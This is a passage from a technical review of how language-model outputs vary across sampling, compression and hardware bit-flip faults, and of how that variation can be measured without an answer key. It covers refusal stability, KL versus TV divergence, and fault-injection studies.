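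The other drawback is the amount of computation. Ten answers have 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 entailment judgements on top of the ten generations, although the shortcut in step 3 usually reduces this. The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained needs only one pass per answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) used Bayesian estimation to reach the same performance with 41% fewer generations on average. Trained probes predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state without sampling any answers, but they need training data and don't directly measure whether answers agree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a technique that steers the model towards answers with different meanings. This may find rare meanings sooner, but the raw shares of steered answers no longer estimate how often the model would normally give each answer.

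### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Safety tests often send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much that result depends on the random seed and temperature. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Each model gave 20 responses per request, for a total of 70,080 across the four models. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

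Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the same measure as the top share. For each request, it is the number of responses with the most common label divided by 20. Larsen also counts the requests whose 20 responses did not all get the same label.

| Model | Mean stability index | Mixed decisions, all 20 responses | Mixed, five seeds at T = 0 | Mixed, five seeds at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
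| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The average share of requests with mixed decisions was 24.9%. Larsen correctly computed the intervals over requests, and Llama's was 24.4% to 30.3%. The 20-response column isn't comparable with the five-seed columns because it uses more responses and draws them from four different distributions. In the five-seed columns, which better isolate the effect of temperature, the average share of mixed decisions across models rose from 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at temperature 1.

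A mixed decision doesn't always mean that a model both refused and complied. Larsen found that the average share of mixed decisions fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when partial help counted as refusal, and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance.

Some of the instability came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to 9 of them (5.8%). At that rate, the judge would account for about 51 of the 81 mixed decisions that Larsen counted for the model across all 876 requests. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of the 643 requests with identical responses. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so a deterministic judge would have been an easy improvement. Larsen also had a second judge label the responses of two models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, and on the responses where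 they agreed, mixed decisions fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so a good deal of variation remains when the labels are fairly clear.

Larsen reports that requests the models complied with more often got less stable responses, and suggests that the models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because most responses were refusals, so a request that got any compliant responses usually got refusals too.

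For Llama, a single response matched the majority of all 20 responses for 92.5% of requests. Using three responses raised this to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 20 responses that defined the majority. With the temperature fixed, one response matched the five-seed majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

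### Whether variation is a defect

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that variation should not be treated as a fault, because a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and one deterministic answer per prompt hides most of it. This can matter for safety. If a model produces a dangerous response in 2% of samples, greedy decoding will probably never show it, but twenty samples would include it at least once about a third of the time. Sampling can also improve answers, since a vote over several sampled solutions to a maths problem often beats a single greedy one.

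Variation can also be harmless. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) give the example "What is a date?", which has correct answers about calendars, fruit and romance. A model that gives all three across its samples has high semantic entropy but has made no mistake. They propose measuring the share of sampled answers that are adequate, and found that this predicted errors better than semantic entropy did on the older models they tested. However, this requires a way to judge adequacy, which brings back the oracle problem that comparing answers with each other was meant to avoid.

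Joshi and colleagues are right to criticise evaluation by a single greedy answer, but their case against deterministic inference is weaker. The batch-invariant routines they criticise remove numerical variation but do not affect sampling. An evaluator can run 20 seeds on a deterministic system, see the spread of answers, and reproduce all 20 later. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits. For ordinary use, they want a stable distribution of answers, with meaning and safety decisions preserved from one draw to the next.

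Some uses need individual answers to be stable as well as their distribution. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that may respond to the same message by asking a question in one run, checking the account in another and recommending escalation in a third. If two customers with identical claims get different refund decisions, a steady overall refund rate does not help the one who got the worse decision. A steady refusal rate is also not enough, because a person who is refused can ask again and may get an answer.

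A majority vote can make such decisions much more repeatable, but only when the model leans clearly one way. If a model approves a claim 90% of the time and otherwise rejects it, two single answers would match 82% of the time, while two separate votes of nine answers each would match 99.8% of the time. If the model approves only 60% of the time, voting raises the match rate from 52% to just 61%. Greedy decoding would normally give both customers the same decision, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the model was almost evenly split.

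## Compressed and noised copies compared with the original model

Unlike a change of seed, which only affects which tokens the software draws, compression alters the weights that produce every later answer. People who compress a model usually still have the original, so they can give both models the same questions. They have usually compared the two models' accuracy on tests with an answer key, but this comparison can miss most of the answers that changed.

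### The same score from different answers

Dutta and colleagues applied six rounding schemes, using 8 or 4 bits, to five chat models, all now old, from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Across seven tests, accuracy typically moved by 0 to 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. The 13.6% came from Llama2-7b on MMLU under an 8-bit scheme called SmoothQuant, which lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, slightly more than the typical range.

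A 4-bit copy of Llama2-13b shows the effect more clearly. The published percentages for MMLU work out to roughly these numbers per 1,000 questions:

| Change from the original to the 4-bit copy | Answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Correct to incorrect | 33 |
| Incorrect to correct | 32 |
| Incorrect to a different incorrect answer | 35 |
| No change | 900 |

The copy gets about one fewer question right than the original model, but 100 of its answers are different. Dutta and colleagues count only the 65 in the first two rows as flips. An evaluator without an answer key can count all 100 by comparing the chosen letters.

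It seems odd that gains and losses balance. The original model had 535 correct answers and 465 incorrect ones, so more answers could become incorrect than could become correct. Also, when an incorrect answer changes, only one of the three other options is correct.

The margins between options explain most of this. When Llama2-13b was right, its top option led the second by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.44 when it was wrong. Rounding shifts the options' probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap two options only if they were close. The copy therefore changed 14.4% of the incorrect answers (67 of 465) but only 6.1% of the correct ones (33 of 535). Of the 67 incorrect answers that changed, 32 became correct. If the switches had been random, about 22 would have become correct, and accuracy would have fallen by 1.1 points instead of 0.1. As Dutta and colleagues point out, the remaining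 options aren't equally likely. A model that gets a question wrong may well have ranked the right answer second.

When the disturbance is large, answers that become correct no longer offset those that become incorrect. The main results list SmoothQuant as not available for the two Yi models, but a separate table shows that it changed 36.4% of Yi-34b's correct answers and 55.2% of its incorrect ones. Even if every changed incorrect answer had become correct, accuracy would have fallen by 13 percentage points.

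Baseline variation could explain some of these flips, but it can't have been large on multiple-choice questions. The mildest scheme, which rounds only the weights and keeps 8 bits, flipped 0.3% to 1.4% of MMLU answers, and that probably includes any variation from the test software itself. This reasoning applies less well to SmoothQuant, because Dutta and colleagues ran it in different software from the other schemes. The results are harder to interpret on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. An 8-bit copy of Llama2-70b scored 54.3% against the original's 54.6%, with 14.3% of answers flipped. Long solutions can diverge without any change to the weights, so the 14.3% should be compared with the flip rate from a repeat run of the original.

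Dutta and colleagues also asked whether users would notice the effects of compression. GPT-4 graded open-ended conversations out of ten, and the largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression scheme. Llama2-13b's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under SmoothQuant, which they attributed to noise in the grading. The same noise presumably affects the scores that fell, so these grades are weaker evidence than the flip counts.

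### How noise can leave perplexity unchanged

Perplexity is another common score for compressed models, and it needs only an existing text. It depends on the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(actual token) )

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text, so lower is better. Suppose the original model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a copy gives them 0.25 and 0.4. Both pairs multiply to 0.1, so both models have a perplexity of 3.16, even though the copy has halved one probability and doubled the other.

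Any noise that is symmetric around zero on the log scale has this effect over a long text, because the pluses and minuses cancel in the average. When Dutta and colleagues plotted the difference in log-probability between a 16-bit model and its compressed copies, token by token, the differences were roughly symmetric. They then added Gaussian noise directly to the log-probabilities of Llama2-13b:

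| Width of the noise (standard deviation) | Perplexity | Actual next token is the model's first choice | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 |

A perplexity this constant suggests that Dutta and colleagues didn't rescale the noisy probabilities to sum to one before computing it. In a real model the softmax does this, which makes the cancellation less complete. On text that the original model had sampled at temperature 1, perplexity would rise by a factor of e^KL, or 1.22 for a KL of 0.20. This rule doesn't hold for human-written text, where a compressed model's perplexity can stay flat, although heavy compression usually raises it. Dutta and colleagues call the added noise an analogy for compression and don't claim that it is an accurate model.

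### 802 altered copies

Flips in final answers depend on the test questions and on how the evaluator extracts the answer. Felicio looked one level lower, at individual tokens, and asked how many top choices change when the probabilities move by a given amount. The study covers 19 open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and nine kinds of perturbation:

- simple rounding of the weights
- two rounding methods that use sample text to limit the damage (GPTQ and AWQ)
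- three pruning methods, which set some of the weights to zero (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT)
- removal of whole layers
- rounding of the key-value cache, where the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens
- Gaussian noise of equal width in every direction, added to the weights.

The texts were maths problems, MMLU questions, a mixture of maths problems with MMLU questions machine-translated into Portuguese, continuations the models wrote for Wikipedia excerpts, and the real continuations of those excerpts. Felicio counts 802 altered copies, but a copy tested on two texts counts twice. Copies of the same model tested on the same text have a lot in common, so Felicio treats the 54 model-text pairs as the independent units when computing intervals.

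Because the study uses teacher forcing, both models predict each next token of the same text, which is usually the original model's greedy answer. If the copy would have written "Paris is the capital" where the original wrote "The capital is Paris", that counts as one changed token at the start. The copy then continues from "The", as the original did, whereas in free generation every later comparison would be between two different sentences.

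### From small shifts to changed tokens

Felicio's main result is that flips grow roughly with the square root of KL but in direct proportion to TV. Two competing tokens are enough to show why. Let p be the leader's probability and g the gap between the two logits. As with numerical variation, a small change of d in the gap moves p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore

TV ≈ p(1 − p) |d|

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) d²

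KL is zero when nothing changes and positive for a change in either direction, so its curve is flat at the bottom and it has no linear term in d. With p = 0.6, narrowing the gap by 0.1 gives a TV of 0.024 and a KL of 0.0012. Narrowing it by 0.2 doubles TV to 0.049 but quadruples KL to 0.0049.

Now consider a long text in which the gap differs from one position to the next. Let ρ be the share of positions per unit of gap, close to zero. A shift of size |d| can change the leader only where the gap is smaller than |d|, which is a share ρ|d| of positions. About half the shifts widen the gap instead of closing it, so

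flip rate ≈ ½ ρ|d|

Felicio checked the assumption about direction at positions with a narrow gap and found that a median of 50.4% of the shifts there reduced the gap. Flips therefore grow in proportion to |d|, as TV does, while KL grows with the square of |d|, so KL quadruples when flips double.

In the same simplified case, where gaps of every relevant size are equally common, the average TV over the text is ρ|d| times the integral of p(1 − p) over all gaps g from zero upwards. Since p(1 − p) is the rate at which p rises with g, and p rises from 0.5 to 1, the integral is ½. The average TV is therefore ½ρ|d|, the same as the flip rate, so the ratio of flips to TV is one.

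Neither simplifying assumption holds for real text. Wide gaps are less common than narrow ones, which lowers TV and pushes the ratio above one. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which raises TV and pushes the ratio below one. The two effects nearly cancel because both are strong when a model is unsure among many tokens. Felicio tested this explanation by simulating equal random noise on the logits at each copy's measured KL, without using measured flips. The simulation predicted the ratio for each pairing of model and text with a median error of 3.2%.

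The ratio of flips to TV had a median of 1.05 over the 802 copies, and 95% of the ratios fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average TV of 0.04 should therefore change its top token at about 4.2% of positions, probably between 3.6% and 5.2%. The ratio rose from 1.00 on maths solutions to 1.21 on the real Wikipedia text.

Gaussian noise caused nearly the same number of flips as the compression methods at equal KL. For each pairing of model and text, Felicio fitted a curve to the other perturbations to predict flips from KL, and the noised copies deviated from it by 0.5% on average. Removing layers caused 5.5% fewer flips than the curve predicted, the largest deviation among the nine perturbations. Noise is therefore a good stand-in for compression when estimating how many tokens will change, but it may not change the same tokens or do the same damage.

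The square-root rule works up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covers rounding to 8, 6 or 5 bits and most 4-bit copies. Above that, it increasingly underestimates flips. TV remains usable at higher KL, but at 2 bits per weight 94% to 100% of the top tokens change, so there is little use in predicting flips.

### The least TV that can change a token

The ratio near one is an empirical regularity, while the earlier rule that TV must be at least half the margin before the top token can change is a theorem. To prove it, let a be the original's top token and b the copy's, with p and q the two models' probabilities. Since b leads in the copy, q(b) − q(a) is zero or more, and adding it to p(a) − p(b) cannot make the total smaller. Rearranged, this gives

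p(a) − p(b) ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)]

The first bracket is the probability a lost, and the second is the probability b gained. TV equals the total probability lost by all the tokens whose probability fell, and also the total gained by all those whose probability rose, so neither bracket can exceed it. Hence p(a) − p(b) ≤ 2 × TV. In the original model, the second choice is at least as probable as b, so the margin is at most p(a) − p(b), and therefore at most 2 × TV.

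In the earlier three-token example, only the close race met this condition. If exactly 0.05 had moved from the top token (0.50) to the second (0.40) in that race, the two would have tied at 0.45. The TV would have been half the margin, so no stricter rule could hold in general. Felicio confirmed the rule at all 2.76 million positions where a token changed.

The theorem also limits the flip rate over a whole text. Pick any threshold h, and let F(h) be the share of positions with a margin below it. Even if all of those flip, each of the others needs a TV of at least h/2, and the average TV restricts how many positions can have that much:

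flip rate ≤ F(h) + 2 × (average TV) / h

If 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2 and the average TV is 0.01, at most 10% + 10% = 20% of positions can flip. At the usual ratio, about 1% would flip. The median copy in the study reached only 16% of its limit, so the limit covers the worst case but is too loose to use as an estimate.

### Comparing figures from different reports

Reports on compressed models usually give divergence as the average KL over a text, which hides how the changes are distributed. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.04, while in another text one token in five has a KL of 0.20 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.04. The flip rate at each token scales with the square root of its KL, which is 0.20 throughout the first text. In the second text, the square root is 0.45 at a fifth of the tokens and zero elsewhere. That averages 0.09, so the second text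 should have fewer than half as many flips.

Maths solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the change. Ordinary prose is closer to the first. Felicio found that the fraction of top tokens that changed, divided by √KL, ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. A reported KL of 0.04 could therefore mean that 2.6% of the top tokens changed, or 11%.

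This matters when someone chooses between two compressed models on the strength of separate reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with the lower divergence was the one that changed more tokens:

| Copies compared | KL gives the wrong order | TV gives the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
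| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is adequate for ranking copies of one model on one text, but total variation (TV) distance is safer for comparing results across reports. An evaluator who can run both the original and the copy might as well count the answers that change between them, since this takes no more computation than either measure.

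### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio developed most of the analyses as the results came in, so the tests with criteria fixed beforehand deserve more weight. In the first of these tests, Felicio registered five predictions about a new kind of text, Python code, and then checked them on eight models from the main study.

| Prediction for the code text | Models that met it |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
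| Median flips per unit of TV between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| TV per unit of √KL, with the root taken at each token, between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| Conversion from average KL to flips predicted within 15% | 3 of 8 |
| Every kind of perturbation within 5.5% of a shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

The prediction about TV had such a wide tolerance that it would have been hard to fail, so the measured range of 0.98 to 1.05 is more informative than the pass. The last prediction was too strict, since only 38% of the original pairings of model and text would have met it. Its failure was still meaningful, because one pruned copy deviated from the shared KL curve by 43% and the typical deviation was three times as large as on the earlier texts. Using TV instead of KL reduced the typical deviation from 7.5% to 2.7%, but Felicio made that comparison after seeing the results.

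The second test used three models from outside the study and four bodies of text. It also included copies that ran in real compression software, whereas the main study had only simulated compression. The square-root rule held in all 12 pairings of model and text. The ratio of flips to TV was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 copies that ran in real software or came from a public release.

Other criteria failed. On code, the median ratio was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. Only 58% of Mistral-Nemo copies on code and 75% on Wikipedia text fell within the expected range, below the required 90%. Predicting flips on one text from TV on another gave median errors of 9.5%, 9.8% and 15.6% for the three models, the last of which exceeded the registered maximum of 10%. Using KL instead gave errors of 34% to 53%. A common 8-bit floating-point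 format went untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

The tests support a ratio of about one, within roughly 10% on unfamiliar models and texts. These tests come from a single-author preprint, and the four other studies of compressed models in this section didn't measure the same ratio.

### A TV of 0.56 with 5% of answers changed

One independent set of figures looks incompatible with a ratio of flips to TV near one. *Accuracy is Not Enough* tested five models on four benchmarks at five levels of rounding. On PIQA, a two-option test of practical common sense, a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B had a TV of 0.560, and 4.84% of its answers flipped. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a TV of 0.009, and 3.26% of its answers flipped. The ratio is 0.09 for Teuken-7B and 3.6 for Mistral-7B.

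However, that TV describes the single token that follows the prompt, while the answer depends on the total score of each option, which is usually many tokens long. A model may become much more likely to start with a different word without changing which option scores highest. The paper also proves that grouping tokens into answers can never increase TV, so the distribution over answers may have changed much less than the distribution over tokens. These figures don't contradict Felicio's ratio, which compares TV and flips at the same positions, but they show that the ratio can't convert a TV measured at the end of a prompt into a share of changed answers.

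On a set of yes-or-no questions in the same benchmarks, the two smallest models answered "True" every time. Both scored 62.2%, the share of questions for which "True" was correct, and their flip rate was zero even at 2 bits. A low flip rate in final answers suggests stability only if the original model's answers vary from question to question.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with copies whose weights were rounded to between 2 and 8 bits. Here too, the copies usually behaved differently from the originals, even when accuracy and perplexity stayed the same. The weights that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to were more sensitive to rounding than those that carry the content forward. All seven authors also worked on *Accuracy is Not Enough*, so the two papers aren't independent confirmations.

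### Changes that build up during generation

Teacher forcing corrects the copy after every token, so Felicio's study does not show how a changed token affects the rest of an answer. Its closest test is of speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a smaller or compressed draft model propose several tokens at a time. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from its own greedy choice. In a widely used serving program, TV measured under teacher forcing predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. The errors with KL were 2.5% to 5.1% on maths and about 18% to 22% on code.

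Even here, the large model replaces each rejected token, so the text never drifts from what that model would write. The test did show that disagreements cluster. In a separate experiment, a formula that treated disagreements as independent overestimated acceptance for all 43 pairs of models, by just over 2 percentage points on average. If flips also cluster when a copy writes freely, (1 − flip rate)^length will understate the share of answers that stay unchanged.

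### Fidelity and task accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a copy follows the original. It is a weak indicator of how well the copy performs the task, as Felicio shows with two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B. Both had a KL of 0.10 nats on maths solutions and nearly the same flip rate. The copy pruned of its smallest weights scored 33.3 points lower on the maths problems. The other, pruned with a method that also considers the inputs each weight multiplies, scored 4.8 points higher than the original.

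*Displacement Is Not Direction* separates the two things with an identity. Let V be the share of questions on which the copy and the original differ in correctness, and f the share of those on which the copy is the one that is right. Then

change in score = V × (2f − 1)

For the 4-bit copy of Llama2-13b, V was 6.49% and f was 0.489, so the copy lost 0.14 points. With the same V and an f of 0.8, it would have gained 3.9 points. Comparing outputs without an answer key can show how many answers changed, but not the value of f.

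The paper then tested whether KL could rank compressed models by quality, using 28 copies of one Qwen model and 41 of a coding model, Devstral. Across all copies, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. The share of matching top tokens, which is one minus the flip rate, did no better, at −0.04 and 0.25. KL still correlated with V in this group, at 0.94 and 0.55, so it reflected how many outcomes changed but not whether they changed for better or worse.

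The paper defined the closest copies partly by the lack of a significant correlation, which is circular. A second definition avoids this problem by taking the copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and the correlations were then −0.07 and −0.23. But those groups contain only 18 and 22 copies with almost equal scores, so chance differences on the benchmarks could hide a weak relation. The results rule out KL as a dependable way to choose among good copies, though it may still carry some information.

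A test on individual programming problems supports the same conclusion. The paper compared one copy with each of five others, using only problems that exactly one of the pair solved. The copy with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than expected by chance. There are many ways to write a correct program, so a copy can differ from the original's wording and still be right. All four authors are affiliated with ByteShape, which made the copy used in all five comparisons and has a commercial interest in how people rank such models. The correlations across the larger groups depend less on any one copy.

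KL divergence and flip rates remain useful for spotting badly damaged copies, since a large divergence nearly always went with a lower score. To find out whether a milder change helped or hurt, someone has to grade answers, but only on questions where the copy and the original disagree, because the other questions don't affect the difference between their scores. For the Llama2-13b copy, an expert would need to check about 100 of every 1,000 questions.

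## Bit flips compared with a fault-free run

A bit flip changes only one stored number, whereas rounding and Gaussian noise slightly change almost every weight. Cosmic radiation, low voltages and worn-out chips all cause accidental flips, and engineers call the temporary ones soft errors. Comparing the faulty model's output with that of the same model without the fault reveals much of the damage without an answer key.

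### A weight in sixteen bits

A 16-bit floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, and the rest hold the fraction:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − bias)

Float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits and a bias of 15. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 fraction bits and a bias of 127, so it covers a far wider range. In both formats, bit 0 is the last fraction bit, bit 14 is the leading exponent bit and bit 15 is the sign.

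A weight of 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. In float16 its exponent is stored as 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping bit 0 adds 1/1,024 to the fraction, and the weight becomes 0.7505. Flipping bit 14 turns 01110 into 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2¹⁵ = 49,152.

| Bit flipped | Float16 | Bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 (last fraction bit) | 0.7505 | 0.7539 |
| 13 (second exponent bit) | 0.0029 | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
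| 14 (leading exponent bit) | 49,152 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| 15 (sign) | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Nearly all weights are smaller than 1, so their bit 14 is 0. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536 in float16 and by about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16.

Integer formats have no exponent. An 8-bit integer weight is a whole number from −128 to 127 times a fixed scale, so flipping even its leading bit changes it by only 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight that shares the scale. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found that 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all their accuracy when two bits of a weight flipped. Among the floating-point formats, float16 held up best and bfloat16 worst. Huang, Di and Li (2026) found the same ranking in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. Protecting the exponent is therefore an obvious defence,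 and Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) combine it with extra training in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*.

### Memory faults and computation faults

A memory fault changes a stored weight, and the model uses the changed value for every token until someone reloads the weight, while a computation fault changes one intermediate result once.

Memory faults, which corrupt a weight, spread differently from computation faults, which corrupt an intermediate result. A linear layer multiplies a table of inputs, with one row per token, by a table of weights. A wrong weight therefore corrupts a whole column of the result, or one feature of every token, while a wrong intermediate result at first affects only a single row. When Sun and colleagues traced one example of each, the memory fault spread to the entire output of the next layer, but the computation fault stayed in its row until a normalisation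 step, which rescales the values, suppressed it.

Many servers have error-correcting memory, which repairs a single flipped bit. Sun and colleagues assume this protection, so they flip two bits per memory fault. Huang and colleagues usually flip one because some hardware lacks full protection. The two sets of memory results therefore aren't directly comparable.

Both studies place their faults at random, which is the right way to estimate the effect of accidental faults. Deliberately chosen flips do far more damage. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that 2 to 18 chosen flips wrecked each of eight unprotected models, while hundreds of thousands of random flips usually had little effect.

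### Running a fault-injection campaign

A fault-injection campaign repeats one small experiment thousands or millions of times:

1. Run each prompt without a fault, using greedy decoding, and save the output. Do this twice, because ordinary run-to-run variation can pass for a fault.
2. Draw a fault at random. This means choosing a layer, a weight or intermediate result within it, a bit, and a stage of the run.
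3. Inject the fault, rerun the prompt, and save the output along with any error message.
4. Undo the fault, so that the next trial starts from a clean model.
5. Compare the two outputs and put the trial in one of four classes.

| Class | How to recognise it | Is an answer key necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Every token matches the fault-free output | No |
| Changed but fluent | Tokens differ, but the text reads normally | Only to tell whether the change did harm |
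| Visibly broken | Repeated or meaningless tokens | No, though someone must set a rule for "broken" |
| Crashed | The program stops or reports an error | No |

An evaluator can sort every trial without an answer key by comparing its output with that of the fault-free run. The key is needed only when the output changed, to tell whether the fault reworded a correct solution or introduced a mistake. According to *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026), earlier fault studies reported either an overall error rate or a change rate, and none measured what fraction of the changes was harmful.

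Reliability engineers call a fault "masked" if it has no effect, and call a wrong result without a warning "silent data corruption". For multiple-choice and maths questions, Sun and colleagues judge both against the correct answer. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) count any token that differs from the fault-free output as corruption. If a fault rewords one sentence of a maths solution but the result is still right, Sun and colleagues would call the fault masked, while Chai, Liu and colleagues would call the output corrupted. The corruption rates in the two papers therefore measure different things.

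### Stage, layer and bit in LLMFI

Huang and colleagues used their fault injector, LLMFI, to test three older models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on thirteen tasks. They ran the models in float16 and injected ten random faults per question in each setting, one at a time.

LLMFI splits a run into three stages. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and fills the key-value cache. It then produces the first token, and after that it decodes the rest one by one. These are average accuracies over the three models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

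| Task and fault | No fault | Prefill | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, computation | 83.71% | 82.81% | 79.47% | 83.71% |
| BoolQ, memory | 83.71% | 82.05% | 83.12% | 83.71% |
| HumanEval, computation | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.48% | 41.99% |
| HumanEval, memory | 42.43% | 38.23% | 37.43% | 41.85% |

The first token of a BoolQ response is the answer, so a later fault can't change it. That result reflects the format of the test and is little evidence of how robust decoding is. A program can still go wrong after its first token, but the average loss from a later fault was under a point, partly because some of those faults occurred after the program was complete.

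Faults did the most damage in the last three or four of the model's stacked blocks. On science questions, accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% with computation faults in any of the first 29 blocks of Phi-3.5-mini, and only one or two points lower, between 80.16% and 80.39%, with faults in the last three. Huang and colleagues suggest that later blocks tend to correct an earlier error, while an error near the end has nothing after it to correct it.

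The choice of bit mattered much more. When Huang and colleagues injected computation faults into Phi during prefill, flipping bit 14 cut BoolQ accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flipping other bits left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. A random fault is unlikely to improve a model by nearly nine points, so the figures for individual bits are probably noisy. They still fit the overall result closely. A random flip hits bit 14 one time in sixteen, so if only that bit did damage, the average loss would be 21.21/16, or 1.33 points, compared with the measured average of 1.29.

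The results for double flips fit the same explanation, because two flips in the same weight hit bit 14 twice as often as one flip does. Across all thirteen tasks, Phi's average accuracy was about 65.5% without faults, 63.97% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.92% with two. The loss more than doubled, from about 1.6 points to 3.6, although Huang and colleagues call the difference slight.

LLMFI starts from a fault-free greedy run but scores accuracy rather than whether the output changed. Answers that become correct can therefore offset answers that become wrong, as happened with compressed models. Accuracy is also insensitive to faults when a model already does badly, which is how Huang and colleagues explain why faults hardly changed the scores on two multilingual tests. Comparing the text with the fault-free output would have avoided this problem, since one wrong answer can change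 to another. Huang and colleagues also noticed that faults sometimes made the DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, which accuracy doesn't identify.

One proposed safeguard needs no answer key. The software generates the first token twice from the same stored context and starts again if the two tokens differ. This caught 82.2% of the computation faults that would have lowered accuracy and delayed the first token by 3.37%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the stored context itself, so both attempts produced the same wrong token.

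### Damaged text behind a small average loss

Sun and colleagues ran over 13 million fault injections, mostly on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average loss was 2.28% of the fault-free score, but random flips appear to affect the generated text more than that figure suggests.

The researchers read the wrong answers to maths problems and sorted them into distorted and subtly wrong outputs. Distorted outputs contained repeated or meaningless tokens. Subtly wrong outputs read normally but contained a mistake, such as a plus sign that became a minus sign in the second step, with the error carrying through to the final answer. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs and computation faults about 1%. These figures probably describe Qwen2.5-7B alone, because the other model, Falcon3-7B, almost never produced distorted text under computation faults. In most settings, the majority of wrong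 outputs were subtly wrong, so a filter for gibberish would miss most of the wrong answers in those settings.

This damage did lower accuracy on the maths problems, where Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.09% of its score under memory faults. The drop was no longer visible once Sun and colleagues averaged that result with results from milder faults and easier tasks. Multiple-choice scores fell by only 1.65% on average. Distorted text can't occur in those tests, because the software compares the scores of the options and the model writes nothing.

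Another of their experiments shows that many outputs can change while a quality score falls only slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks. On a translation task, memory faults in the router changed its choices in 78.6% of trials, and at least one output token changed in 47.4% of those trials. The translation therefore changed in at least 37% of all trials, but the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell by only 2.1%. Many of the new translations were presumably about as good as the old ones.

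Models can also recover from a fault partway through an answer. When Sun and colleagues let models write out their working for maths problems, computation faults during that working barely affected the accuracy of the final answers.

### Faults in GPU instructions

LLMFI and the software from Sun and colleagues alter the model's weights and intermediate results. A real chip also computes memory addresses, and a fault in an address can stop the program. Chai and colleagues included such faults by flipping bits in the registers that hold the operands of individual GPU instructions. They tested six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters.

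With one fault per run, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a changed token, and with eight faults, 85.6% did. If the faults had acted independently, the second figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸, or 85.9%, so there is little sign that they amplified or cancelled each other.

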